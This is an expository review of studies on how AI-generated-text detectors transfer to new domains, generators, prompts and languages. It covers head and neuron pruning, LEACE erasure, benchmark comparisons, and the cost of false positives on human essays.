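Switching off layer 1 gave the best average result on new SemEval domains, a gain of 3.0 points, but the change for single pairs of training and test domains ranged from 7.1 points lower to 18.9 higher. Switching off layer 4 gave a smaller average gain of 1.6 points but never lowered the result by more than 1.6 points on any pair, so it would be the safer choice when the domain of the text is not known in advance.

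The SemEval averages appear to include in-domain scores. The paper also reports the average accuracy when transferring from each domain, and those five figures average 66.4, not 73.0. Weighting 66.4 and an in-domain score of about 99 four to one gives 73.0. The same calculation turns 78.8 into 82.8 for new generators. If this is right, the detector transferred less well than the table shows, and removing layer 1 gained nearly 4 points on new domains instead of 3. The midpoint of the paper's confidence interval for that gain, 0.8 to 6.7 points, is 3.7, which fits the larger figure.

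The intervals for chosen coordinates and tree depth both include zero. On new generators, only layer 4 has an interval that excludes zero, with a gain of about one point.

The most impressive RoBERTa result is on GPT-3D, where selecting heads raised accuracy from 70.1 to 79.2 on a domain and generator the classifier had not trained on. But the team selected the heads using validation texts from all three domains and both generators, so the selection had already taken the test domain and generator into account. Someone facing an unknown generator could not select heads this way, and someone with labelled texts from every domain and generator could train on them instead.

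SemEval is a better test of the chosen heads because the team reused them there without choosing again. Removing them raised the score by 1.3 points on new domains and lowered it by 2.8 on new generators. The team also trained classifiers on GPT-3D and tested them on SemEval. The full embedding scored 76.4, slightly better than the versions without the chosen heads (75.6) or coordinates (75.4).

Combining methods did not help either. The largest average gain from switching off a single layer's heads was on a small sample of GPT-4 text, where accuracy on new domains rose from 64.3 to as much as 82.0, but there was no comparable gain on the larger GPT-4o set. Most of the pruned detectors still scored below chance on the hardest pairs of domains and generators in GPT-3D.

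### BERT and decoder models

The gains depended heavily on the model that produced the embeddings. The team also tried BERT and two decoder models, which generate text and in which each token draws only on earlier ones. Phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters and MiniCPM has about one billion. These are the GPT-3D scores with both domain and generator new:

| Removed | BERT | Phi-2 | MiniCPM |
|---|---|---|---|
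| Nothing | 71.1 | 86.7 | 80.5 |
| All heads in layer 1 | 69.3 | 78.0 | 56.3 |
| All heads in layer 4 | 69.6 | 87.2 | 78.0 |
| Chosen heads | 73.1 | – | – |
| Chosen coordinates | 85.2 | 86.7 | – |
| Top-level structure (LEACE) | 70.9 | 86.1 | 80.2 |
| Tree depth (LEACE) | 71.8 | 87.0 | 80.6 |

Removing coordinates took BERT from 71.1 to 85.2, close to Phi-2, which has about 25 times as many parameters. This is the largest average gain in the study outside the small GPT-4 sample. The result has a milder version of the same weakness as the chosen heads, because the coordinate search used Wikipedia and Reddit texts from GPT-3D, two of the three test domains. The team picked these two domains because transfer between them was worst. RoBERTa gained only 2.7 points from the same procedure, so a gain this large may be particular to BERT. There is no SemEval result for the pruned BERT.

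For the decoder models, the best improvement was half a point, and switching off layer 1 hurt performance badly. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that encoders store separate properties in separate coordinates and heads, while a decoder's one-directional attention limits this separation. They did not test this explanation. Phi-2 also starts from a much higher score, which leaves less room for improvement, but this cannot fully explain the result for MiniCPM.

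The team also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Removing the directions with the least variance changed little for RoBERTa, BERT or Phi-2, while removing the quarter of directions with the most variance hurt all three. PCA ranks directions by how much the texts differ along them, which may not match how much each direction misleads a detector. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) similarly found that PCA helped remove the source or language of a document from its embedding, but less consistently than LEACE.

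### What the removed parts contained

To find out what the coordinate search had removed from BERT, the team trained classifiers to predict the ten sentence properties from the remaining embedding, a technique called probing. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the removed coordinates carried the property:

| Property | Full embedding | Without chosen coordinates | Without layer 1 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
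| Sentence length | 73.8 | 44.1 | 77.9 |
| Top-level structure | 60.7 | 36.7 | 63.6 |
| Which word it contains | 24.5 | 8.4 | 30.2 |
| Number of the object | 82.9 | 65.7 | 83.0 |
| Number of the subject | 87.3 | 72.7 | 88.3 |
| Tense | 89.2 | 82.7 | 88.7 |
| Two words swapped | 86.9 | 78.3 | 88.6 |

The coordinates that hurt transfer seem to hold much of BERT's information about sentence length, overall structure and word choice. This fits the idea that the classifier had been relying on features of particular domains. But removing any large set of coordinates would lower the scores for these properties somewhat, and the team did not test removing the same number at random.

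Switching off the first layer hardly affected prediction of the same properties and improved it for several. These tests do not capture what that layer contributes to poor transfer.

The LEACE experiments test the properties more directly by removing one at a time and measuring the effect on detection. On new SemEval domains, erasing top-level structure gave the largest gain, 2.1 points. Erasing word identity gained 1.1 points on average, but results for individual pairs ranged from a loss of 8.5 to a gain of 11.0. Erasing sentence length made no difference on average. The large loss of length information in the probing table may therefore be a side effect of the coordinate search rather than the reason it worked, though the probing used BERT and the erasure used RoBERTa.

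Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that a detector should ignore overall syntax, because the syntactic differences between human and machine text vary by domain, and should rely on noticing ungrammatical sentences. The evidence for the second recommendation is weak, since erasing the three kinds of error from the embedding lowered accuracy on new generators by only 0.6 or 0.7 points.

A follow-up, *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), looked for interpretable features of machine text and found long-winded introductions, repetition and excessive use of synonyms. A prompt that asks for less formal, more personal writing can suppress these stylistic habits.

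### Confounding neurons in fine-tuned detectors

Kuznetsov and colleagues used encoders not trained for detection. Borile and Abrate (2025), in *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text*, tested a related idea on fully fine-tuned encoders. They looked for "confounding neurons", units inside a detector that respond to a text's topic rather than its author. In BERT, these are among the 3,072 units in the middle of each layer's feed-forward block, which total 36,864 across the 12 layers.

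They fine-tuned BERT on human and machine essays about two topics, car-free cities and distance learning, from the DAIGT collection. The search for confounding neurons then had four steps:

1. Pick five keywords for each topic, such as "car" and "transportation", by finding words that are common in essays on that topic and rare elsewhere.
2. Estimate how much each neuron's response to those keywords contributes to the model's output. The team used integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient while increasing the input in small steps from zero to its actual value.
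3. Keep only neurons that score highly on both human and machine essays, since a neuron that responds to a topic word in both classes is probably not tracking authorship.
4. Set the highest-scoring neurons to zero whenever the detector runs, without further training.

The published code removes up to 50 neurons, one at a time. The best accuracies and the gains over the original detector were:

| Test texts | Accuracy after removal | Gain, points |
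|---|---|---|
| DAIGT essays on other topics | 95% | 1.7 |
| HC3 answers | 83% | 6.9 |
| XSum news | 89% | 3.0 |
| M4 | 66% | 3.4 |
| Ghostbuster essays, news and fiction | 76% | 2.1 |

Removing about 20 neurons, or 0.05% of the total, produced most of the improvement, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. Over five runs with different random seeds, the gain averaged 5.2 points on HC3 and 4.0 on XSum, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 2.7. Removal therefore helps fairly reliably, but the size of the gain varies widely. A RoBERTa detector gained between 0.1 and 6.2 points, depending on the test set. When BERT was trained on HC3 instead, it gained 4.1 points on HC3 topics it had not seen and 0.6 on DAIGT, but lost 0.2 on XSum.

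Borile and Abrate plot test accuracy against the number of neurons removed, but give no rule for choosing that number without labelled test texts. They report accuracy but not AUROC. Zeroing neurons shifts a detector's scores, so part of the gain could come from correcting a badly placed threshold, which doesn't require removing neurons.

The method can lower accuracy when topic and authorship overlap. If a dataset has no topic labels, the method groups the essays automatically by the words that occur together. Some groups contained almost only human or almost only machine essays. Neurons found from those groups were useful for detection, and removing them lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on other DAIGT essays, 5.2 on HC3 and 4.1 on XSum. Removing neurons found from groups that mixed both classes raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.4 points.

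Most confounding neurons were in the early layers, while almost all the neurons that mattered most for detection were in the last layers. This agrees with Kuznetsov and colleagues' finding that the first layer's heads were the best to switch off for new domains. Borile and Abrate ranked neurons by how well their activity predicted a text's topic and found that nearly half were good predictors. Removing 10,000 of these, 27% of all neurons, raised accuracy by about 6 points on both HC3 and XSum.

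### Keeping directions instead of removing them

A detector can lose that many neurons because the evidence of authorship is highly redundant. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, measured this with a logistic regression on BERT's first-token vectors from all 12 layers, which total 9,216 numbers per text. For each of six generators, they replaced the roughly 50 to 90 numbers most useful for detection with their averages. Accuracy fell by at most 0.11 points for five of the generators and by 1.06 for the sixth, Cohere.

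They also tried the reverse, a classifier that uses only the most useful numbers in the embedding, at most 1.4% of the total. On families of generators it had not trained on, it scored between 76.3% and 93.7%, while a classifier with all 9,216 numbers scored between 88.6% and 99.7%. Whether removing parts helps therefore depends on which parts are removed, and searching the training data for the most useful parts does not find the ones that transfer best. The full embedding also did much better here than in Kuznetsov and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that this classifier trained on several families of generators at once, while theirs trained on a single generator or domain.

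Research with larger decoder models has instead kept only a few directions. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* used PCA to reduce each layer of Llama-3-8B from 4,096 dimensions to 100, with almost no change in detection. This agrees with the earlier finding that low-variance directions neither help nor harm detection.

*SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) keeps only one direction per layer of a frozen 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. In the simplest version, this direction points from the average human text to the average machine text. The detector measures how closely a new text aligns with the direction in each layer and combines the results with a logistic regression. When trained on one domain and tested on others, it beat a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base by roughly 7 to 14 F1 points. GPT-Neo has more than 20 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base,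 so the larger model may account for some or all of the gain.

Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, found a case where the useful parts of an embedding are also the misleading ones, although all of this work assumes they are different. In several fine-tuned encoders, most of the signal that carried over to new generators lay along one direction, which roughly orders texts by how predictable their wording is. Polished human prose is also predictable, so the same direction leads detectors to flag it as machine-written.

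Erasing this direction with LEACE preserved detection of new generators, but it raised the false positive rate on formal student essays by 10.7 percentage points when the threshold was set to catch 90% of machine texts. Penalizing the direction during training was worse for transfer. As the penalty grew, performance on unseen generators fell from 0.94 to 0.36, while in-domain AUROC fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

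## Performance on unseen topics, prompts and generators

A detector in use has to classify texts that differ from its training data. They may be a different kind of writing, be in another language, or come from a different prompt or chatbot. A new prompt or chatbot changes only the machine-written texts, so a detector with a fixed threshold still flags the same share of human texts and can get worse only by missing more machine-written ones. A new kind of writing or language changes the human texts too, so false positives can also rise.

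Many tests change several things at once. When RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 96.8% on HC3 to 79.7% on ELI5, both the generator and the collection of human answers had changed. The M4 corpus makes it easier to test the effect of the generator separately because it contains texts from different generators in the same domains.

### New domains

*M4* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2023) contains 147,895 human and machine texts in seven languages. The English part has five sources: Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, Reddit answers, arXiv abstracts and peer reviews from PeerRead. Six models generated counterparts from titles or questions: ChatGPT, GPT-4, OpenAI's earlier davinci-003, Cohere, Dolly-v2 and BLOOMz. The team kept only texts of at least 1,000 characters. The organizers of the SemEval-2024 competition later extended M4 with more languages, domains and new tasks.

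The team trained a separate RoBERTa-base on each domain, usually with about 2,000 human and 2,000 machine texts. These are its accuracies on ChatGPT and human text:

| Trained on | Wikipedia | WikiHow | Reddit | arXiv | PeerRead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 99.7% | 48.2% | 48.7% | 55.6% | 60.7% |
| WikiHow | 18.3% | 99.7% | 89.3% | 96.9% | 84.4% |
| Reddit | 79.1% | 82.4% | 89.7% | 99.5% | 80.6% |
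| arXiv | 91.5% | 75.7% | 95.9% | 100% | 52.4% |
| PeerRead | 58.2% | 66.0% | 75.1% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

The first four test sets are half human and half machine. PeerRead's precision and recall imply that only about a quarter of its test texts are machine-written, so labelling every review human would be about 76% accurate.

RoBERTa was nearly perfect on domains it was trained on, except Reddit, where it caught every ChatGPT answer but mislabeled about a fifth of the human ones as ChatGPT's. Results on new domains depended heavily on which domain was used for training and which for testing. The detector trained on arXiv scored 91.5% on Wikipedia, while the one trained on Wikipedia scored 55.6% on arXiv.

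The lowest accuracy is 18.3%, far below chance, from the WikiHow detector on Wikipedia articles. It caught 7.8% of ChatGPT's articles and, as its accuracy implies, flagged 71% of the human ones. These rates limit its AUROC to at most 0.71 × 0.078 + 0.29, or about 0.34. The detector therefore tends to rank human articles as more machine-like than ChatGPT's, which changing the threshold could not repair. The Wikipedia detector failed differently on WikiHow. It labelled nearly everything human, so a lower threshold might have helped.

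According to the paper's abstract, detectors tend to mistake machine text for human text in unfamiliar cases. RoBERTa also made the opposite error. The detector trained on arXiv caught every ChatGPT review in PeerRead but also flagged about 63% of the human reviews as machine-written.

Wang and colleagues found that Reddit was the best domain to train on and academic text the worst, which they attribute to the very specific style of academic writing. For RoBERTa on ChatGPT text, Reddit was also the best, but Wikipedia was the worst and arXiv the second best.

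### New generators in the same domain

For the second set of tests the team kept the domain fixed, either arXiv or Wikipedia, and changed the generator. They also tested other detectors, including ELECTRA and a logistic regression on 14 GLTR measurements of how highly a language model ranks each word. The averages below cover only tests on something new, and leave out PeerRead as a test set because of its different mix:

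| What changed | RoBERTa | ELECTRA | GLTR measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain, with ChatGPT text | 73.7% | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Domain, with davinci-003 text | 57.9% | 61.0% | 69.0% |
| Generator, on arXiv | 94.7% | 71.7% | 77.1% |
| Generator, on Wikipedia | 99.2% | 64.4% | 80.8% |

RoBERTa was the worst of the three detectors on new domains but by far the best on new generators, so the detectors cannot be ranked on a single scale of robustness.

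The paper attributes ELECTRA's better results on new domains to its pretraining, which trained it to spot replaced words. If that were the reason, ELECTRA should also transfer well to new generators, but it did worst there. The results tables label ELECTRA as the large version, so its size could also explain part of its lead over RoBERTa-base on new domains.

One possible reason RoBERTa handles new generators better than new domains is that all the texts in a domain were collected the same way. If the human abstracts have unusual line breaks, for example, a detector that learns them will recognize those abstracts whichever generator wrote the others, but will fail on Reddit posts. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that RoBERTa relies on such formatting in arXiv abstracts. Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of shortcut with LIME, which estimates how much each word influences a decision, and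 concluded that their detectors relied on word distribution instead. But LIME normally works by deleting words, so it would not reveal whether a detector relies on spacing.

RoBERTa detectors generally transferred well between generators, but not to BLOOMz. Those trained on the other three generators detected only 55% to 65% of BLOOMz's arXiv abstracts, whereas the one trained on BLOOMz detected at least 97% of the abstracts by each generator. The paper suggests that BLOOMz writes differently because its developers tuned it mainly on standard language-processing tasks. The commercial detector GPTZero also did badly on BLOOMz, detecting at most 7.6% of its texts in any domain. The paper gives identical Wikipedia results for the RoBERTa detectors trained on Cohere and on BLOOMz, which may be a copying error, so RoBERTa's Wikipedia average is less certain.

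A chatbot can also change while keeping its name. The team collected new ChatGPT answers to the same Reddit questions in September 2023, six months after the first set. A multilingual RoBERTa trained on the March answers got an F1 of 99.4 on the September ones. Training on September and testing on March gave 95.8, so the update did little harm to detection.

### Predictability and unseen topics

*AI-generated text boundary detection with RoFT* (Kushnareva, Gaintseva and colleagues, 2023) reports a result similar to the GLTR classifier's lead on new domains, but on a different task. Each text in the RoFT dataset has ten sentences. A person wrote the opening ones and a language model wrote the rest, and the detector must find where the machine text begins. On the ChatGPT version of the dataset, always giving the most common answer is right about 14% of the time.

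The team fine-tuned RoBERTa to read the whole passage. For comparison, they ran each passage through a small language model and gave a set of decision trees the mean and standard deviation of the token log probabilities in each sentence. On familiar topics, the best RoBERTa model located the boundary exactly in 54.6% of the ChatGPT passages, compared with 50.8% for the trees using probabilities from Microsoft's Phi-1.5.

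They then trained on three of the four topics (presidential speeches, recipes, New York Times articles and short stories) and tested on the fourth. RoBERTa's accuracy fell sharply on every topic, and the predictability classifiers beat it on all four. On recipes, RoBERTa tended to label the entire passage machine-written. Recipes often contain numbered lists, which are also common in ChatGPT's writing, so RoBERTa may have mistaken the lists for a sign of machine authorship. The predictability classifiers also had trouble with recipes, and every method did markedly worse on unseen New York Times articles.

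New generators reversed the order. The team trained on the original RoFT data with one generator left out and tested on that generator's passages. These are the shares of boundaries located exactly:

| Generator left out | Best RoBERTa | Trees with Phi-1.5 | Trees with Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 40.9% | 27.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-2 | 8.8% | 12.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 19.7% | 15.3% | 16.2% |
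| CTRL, politics setting | 59.1% | 23.9% | 19.5% |
| CTRL, no setting | 60.6% | 19.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-2 tuned on recipes | 23.9% | 12.9% | 12.4% |

RoBERTa led on five of the six. All the scores are low, and finding a boundary is harder than labelling a whole text, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary detector would be right. Predictability measurements held up better than RoBERTa on new topics but worse on new generators. This pattern matters more than the scores because M4 found it too. A classifier that uses only word probabilities has few ways to memorize a topic, which could explain the advantage on new topics. Taking the maximum of the two kinds of prediction scored about 3% higher on unseen topics than the best single method.

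### New prompts

M4 used two to eight prompts for each English domain but did not test them separately. *On the Generalization of Training-Based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, October 2023) tested prompts separately. Its dataset, HC-Var, covers news, reviews, essays and question answering. ChatGPT responded to three prompts for each task, and most of the prompts set a word limit. RoBERTa-base had an F1 of at least 0.98 when training and test texts came from the same task and mix of prompts.

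For question answering, the prompts asked for a plain answer, an answer in the style of a Reddit or Quora user, or an explanation for a five-year-old. A RoBERTa-base trained on the plain answers had an F1 of 0.64 on the explanations for a five-year-old, and one trained on the Reddit-style answers had 0.79. One trained on the explanations did better on the other styles, with 0.89 on plain answers and 0.93 on Reddit-style ones. All the detectors labelled nearly all the human texts correctly, so the low scores came from missed ChatGPT text.

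Xu and colleagues give two reasons why a detector transfers better between some prompts than others. It transfers well between prompts that produce similar text, and it transfers better when the ChatGPT texts it was trained on are closer to human writing. They measured this closeness with MAUVE, a score that compares the distributions of two collections of text.

They support the second reason with a simple geometric model. Each text is a point with two coordinates. The first, *x*₁, measures features that really do separate ChatGPT from people, and the second, *x*₂, measures something irrelevant, such as length. Human texts scatter around (0, 0) and the ChatGPT training texts scatter equally widely around a centre (*θ*₁, *θ*₂). The best boundary for this training data is the line halfway between the two centres, at a right angle to the line that joins them:

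*θ*₁*x*₁ + *θ*₂*x*₂ = (*θ*₁² + *θ*₂²)/2

The ratio of *θ*₂ to *θ*₁ is therefore the weight the detector gives the irrelevant feature relative to the useful one. Suppose *θ*₁ must be at least 1 for a text to count as ChatGPT's. If the ChatGPT centre is 1.25 units from the human centre, *θ*₂ and the ratio can each be at most 0.75. If it is 5 units away, both can reach 4.9. Training on ChatGPT texts that are far from the human ones makes classification easy, but it also allows the detector to rely much more on a misleading feature.

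In this model, the outcome is possible but not inevitable. When the centre is 5 units away and every permitted direction is equally likely, the ratio exceeds 0.75 about 53% of the time. Text from a distant prompt would still train a good detector if it differed from human writing mainly in the useful feature.

Review length is the team's main real example. When they removed the word limits from the review prompts, ChatGPT wrote much longer reviews than people did, and a detector trained on those reviews tended to label short ChatGPT reviews as human.

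A larger study complicates the advice to train on human-like text. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) had seven open models write 504,000 texts with six prompting methods in four domains. They asked the models to match the length of the human texts, and removed headings, bullet points and stock openings such as "Certainly!". They then fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-base and DeBERTa-v3-small separately on each combination of model, prompt and domain.

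Most changes of prompt had a small effect, but classifiers transferred worst to and from a prompt that included three human-written examples, with accuracies of 80% to 89%. Human examples should make a model's writing more like people's, so if Xu and colleagues are right, classifiers should transfer well from this prompt. Xia and colleagues did not use MAUVE to measure how close the writing was to people's, so their results are only suggestive evidence against Xu and colleagues' account.

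### Linguistic differences

Xia and colleagues' other tests also changed one thing at a time. Detectors trained on text by Qwen or Solar models did poorly on Llama's text, while transfer among the other models was steadier. Performance dropped most on new domains. Detectors trained on paper abstracts had accuracy as low as 57% on news, though those trained on reviews or question answering did better there.

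To look for causes, the team measured 80 linguistic features, such as the frequency of the passive voice, past tenses and particular pronouns. For each feature they took the gap between human and machine text in the training data and subtracted the same gap in the test data. They then calculated the correlation between these shifts and the detectors' accuracies. The strongest overall correlations for each kind of change were:

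| What changed | XLM-RoBERTa | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.116 (present tense) | 0.109 (passive voice) |
| Generator | 0.385 (the pronoun "it") | 0.416 (past tense) |
| Domain | 0.287 (passive voice) | 0.296 (passive voice) |

Even the largest correlation, 0.416, accounts for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy. Testing 80 features also produces some correlations by chance. After the team corrected for this, between 15 and 58 features remained significant for new generators, depending on the encoder and the method, and at most ten for new prompts. None remained significant for new domains, where detectors failed most. The paper therefore has weak support for its suggestion that abstracts make poor training data because they contain many passive verbs.

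Some individual combinations gave much higher correlations. On Llama's product reviews, the best feature's correlation with transfer between prompts was above 0.7 for both encoders. With so few scores, the best of 80 features could exceed 0.4 by chance, but a correlation above 0.7 is less likely to be chance. The best features differed between combinations, so no single linguistic feature explains transfer in general.

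The method can also miss features that hurt transfer in both directions, though it can find those that hurt it in only one. Swapping the training and test sets reverses the sign of a shift. If a mismatch in sentence length lowers accuracy equally in both directions, the low accuracies fall at both ends of the scale and the correlation is near zero. Xia and colleagues state that their correlations do not establish causes.

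### What a few labelled texts recover

Poor accuracy on a new task does not mean that a detector has learned nothing useful about it. Xu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on 4,000 human and 4,000 ChatGPT texts from each of HC-Var's four tasks and tested it on the other three. They then gave it five human and five ChatGPT texts from the new task and retrained only its classification head. As a control, they did the same with a pretrained RoBERTa that had never trained on detection. The F1 scores, with ranges over the three possible training tasks, were:

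| New task | Detector, unchanged | Detector, new head | Plain RoBERTa, new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.835–0.946 | 0.972–0.991 | 0.959 |
| Reviews | 0.854–0.981 | 0.901–0.987 | 0.839 |
| Essays | 0.681–0.858 | 0.901–0.967 | 0.871 |
| Question answering | 0.771–0.819 | 0.772–0.860 | 0.697 |

After retraining, the average over all twelve pairs of tasks rose from 0.856 to 0.921. Before retraining, the news detector recognized few human essays as human, while the essay detector mistook many ChatGPT answers for human writing.

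Xu and colleagues use the term "transferable features" for what carries over to new tasks. In a plot of the encoder's embeddings, human and ChatGPT texts were well separated on tasks it had not trained on. This suggests that part of the problem was a badly placed decision boundary, which ten texts can help to move. For these tests, the team chose to report F1 at a threshold of 0.5 instead of AUROC, so it is unclear how much of the gain would have come from changing the threshold alone.

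The control shows that training on another task helped. With the same ten texts, the detector's encoder beat the plain one in every pair, by margins ranging from 0.013 for news to 0.163 for question answering. But all the machine texts came from ChatGPT, so these results cover new tasks, not new generators.

### A signal that exists before fine-tuning

In May 2026 Smirnov argued that most of the signal useful for detecting text from new generators is already in the pretrained encoder, and that fine-tuning mainly amplifies it. On generators absent from the training data, a linear classifier on the embeddings of an encoder not fine-tuned for detection had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.831 for the fully fine-tuned detector. Since chance is 0.5, the linear classifier achieved 76% of the fine-tuned detector's advantage over chance.

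That figure alone cannot show that the two detectors use the same signal, since detectors can get similar scores from different signals. Two other experiments provide more direct evidence.

Smirnov split the fine-tuned detector's output into a part that follows the predictability direction already present in the pretrained encoder, and a remainder. On new generators, the first part had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.86 and the remainder only 0.55 to 0.60. When Smirnov compared human and machine texts with similar positions along this direction, the detector's AUROC dropped from 0.85 to 0.58 on new generators but stayed at 0.99 on familiar news text. Fine-tuning had evidently taught the detector other cues, but they worked mostly on familiar text.

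This is fairly good evidence that the detector depends on a signal it did not have to learn. The paper's most striking comparison is less convincing. On held-out generators, a classifier fitted to a frozen encoder with about 25 labelled texts per class had an AUROC of 0.893, compared with 0.831 for a detector fine-tuned on about 30,000 texts. But an appendix calls the few labelled texts "target" labels, which suggests that they came from the same source as the test. The small classifier therefore seems to have had information that the fine-tuned detector lacked. The appendix also reports that without such labels the frozen encoder did worse than fine-tuning on all three architectures in that test. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that a few labelled texts from the new source would have improved the fine-tuned detector too.

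When both methods were trained on the same data, full fine-tuning did better on four of five architectures. Smirnov acknowledges this and does not claim that a frozen encoder beats fine-tuning. The remaining 24% of the advantage over chance is still a substantial part of a detector's performance on new generators, so the paper's phrase "read, not learned" is an overstatement.

The signal also seems to depend on when the generators were released. In tests on New York Times articles and text from 2025 commercial models, the direction in the original encoders had an AUROC between 0.25 and 0.50, which is chance or worse. It did not beat the fine-tuned detector in any of 27 comparisons.

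### New languages

M4 includes a test of transfer between languages with the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues trained it on English human and ChatGPT text from all five domains and tested it on six other languages. For comparison they also trained it on each of those languages:

| Test language | Kind of text | Trained on English | Trained on the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Question answering | 97.5% | 99.4% |
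| Arabic | Wikipedia | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Bulgarian | News | 80.8% | 96.9% |
| Indonesian | News | 76.9% | 98.4% |
| Russian | Mixed sources | 76.6% | 97.5% |
| Urdu | News | 57.7% | 99.9% |

The two languages with the best transfer have the same kinds of text as the English data, which includes Reddit answers and Wikipedia articles but no news. Some of the drop for the other languages may therefore be due to the change of domain. Detectors trained on other languages also transferred poorly. The one trained on Chinese got 61.8% on English, and the one trained on Urdu labelled almost every text in other languages as machine-written.

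Performance fell further when both the language and the generator changed than when only one did. A detector trained on Russian ChatGPT text scored 97.5% on similar text and 84.7% on Russian davinci-003 text. The English-trained detector scored 76.6% on Russian ChatGPT text and 54.1%, close to chance, on Russian davinci-003 text.

Training on all seven languages gave at least 95% accuracy on ChatGPT text in every language except Bulgarian, where it was 83.4%. Training on a language was thus usually enough for accurate detection when the generator and domain were also familiar.

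Smirnov repeated part of the frozen-encoder experiment in Chinese, using XLM-RoBERTa and the Chinese half of HC3. On a new generator, the classifier on the frozen encoder had an AUROC of 0.832, compared with 0.869 for the fully fine-tuned detector. As in English, most of the signal was present before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning still improved the AUROC.

M4's Chinese machine text comes only from ChatGPT and davinci-003. In *C-ReD*, Qing, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a newer Chinese benchmark with nine generators, including models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao. It has 12,997 human and 115,613 machine texts, covering news, question answering, film reviews, school-leaving essays and academic writing, with an extra set of news in traditional characters.

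The benchmark's "RoBERTa" is OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, an English model whose tokenizer usually splits a Chinese character into several tokens. Without further training, its AUROC ranged from 0.37 to 0.65, depending on model size and domain. The team fine-tuned it on text from seven generators and held out Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash for testing. They report a dramatic improvement in all domains and only a small difference in performance between the seven training generators and the two held-out ones.

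They also tested simpler prompts for academic writing. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa's AUROC was 0.957–0.991 on text from the original prompts and 0.920–0.983 on text from the simpler ones. The largest drop was 0.037. Prompts had a far larger effect in HC-Var, but those results are F1 scores, so the two are not directly comparable.

Finally, the team trained the detectors only on C-ReD's question-answering texts and tested them on M4's Chinese answers. The AUROCs before and after this training were:

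| Detector | ChatGPT, before | ChatGPT, after | davinci-003, before | davinci-003, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 0.606 | 0.817 | 0.635 | 0.647 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.568 | 0.889 | 0.399 | 0.745 |
| ImBD | 0.975 | 0.992 | 0.976 | 0.982 |

For RoBERTa, only the ChatGPT results fit Qing and colleagues' description of this as strong transfer. The training data included GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, but not davinci-003, on which RoBERTa-base barely improved. ImBD, which scores a text's word choices with a language model tuned to favour machine-like style, did better before any Chinese training than RoBERTa did after it.

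The choice of encoder may matter as much as the training data here. Wang and colleagues' XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned only on English text, was 97.5% accurate on M4's Chinese ChatGPT answers, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.95. This multilingual encoder did better than an English encoder trained on thousands of Chinese examples, although it had the advantage of training texts from the same project and generator as the test texts.

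## Human text labelled as machine-written

Precision falls when ChatGPT wrote only a few of the texts, and the FPR decides how far. Suppose again that ChatGPT wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and that a detector catches 80% of them:

| False positive rate | ChatGPT essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Human share of flagged essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 53% |

At a 10% FPR, most of the flagged students are innocent, even though 89% of the detector's labels are correct.

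A flag multiplies the odds that a machine wrote the text by the ratio of TPR to FPR. The odds here start at 1 to 9, because ChatGPT wrote 100 of the 1,000 essays. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, the ratio is 80 and a flag raises the odds to 80 to 9, but with an FPR of 10% the ratio is 8 and the odds rise only to 8 to 9. If ChatGPT had written only 20 of the essays, the detector with a 1% FPR would flag 16 of those and about 10 human essays, so 38% of its flags would be wrong.

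These figures cover one check per essay. At a 1% FPR, a student who hands in 20 honest essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag if errors are independent. They are unlikely to be independent, because a person's style stays fairly constant, so false flags probably fall on fewer students, each of whom gets several.

### Plain RoBERTa against specialised detectors

A detector can look very safe on the benchmark that supplied its training data. In their July 2026 study, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa in the ordinary way on four benchmarks and compared it with the detector that each benchmark's developers had proposed or found best. One was FAID, where RoBERTa did better than a contrastive detector on unfamiliar essays. The other three were:

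- **IntelLabs** (peer reviews). Its detector, Anchor, has no trained weights and learns only a threshold for each generator.
- **MAGE** (ten domains). The best detector its developers tested was Longformer.
- **MIRAGE** (five domains). Its detector, DetectAnyLLM, trains on the same 500 pairs of human and GPT-3.5-polished texts as RoBERTa.

| Benchmark | Measure | Specialised detector | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
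|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs, GPT-4o reviews | TPR at 0.1% FPR | 63.5% | 100.0% | – |
| IntelLabs, Gemini 1.5 reviews | TPR at 0.1% FPR | 59.7% | 99.99% | – |
| MAGE | AUROC | 0.990 | – | 0.982 |
| MIRAGE | AUROC | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.963 |
| MIRAGE | TPR at 5% FPR | 77.3% | 76.7% | 85.9% |

On IntelLabs, RoBERTa also beat Anchor on reviews by Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which neither detector had seen in training. The comparison gave RoBERTa an advantage, because it could learn from the labelled reviews while Anchor could only adjust its thresholds. A perfect score may also mean that the human and machine reviews differ in layout or length, as some human and machine arXiv abstracts did.

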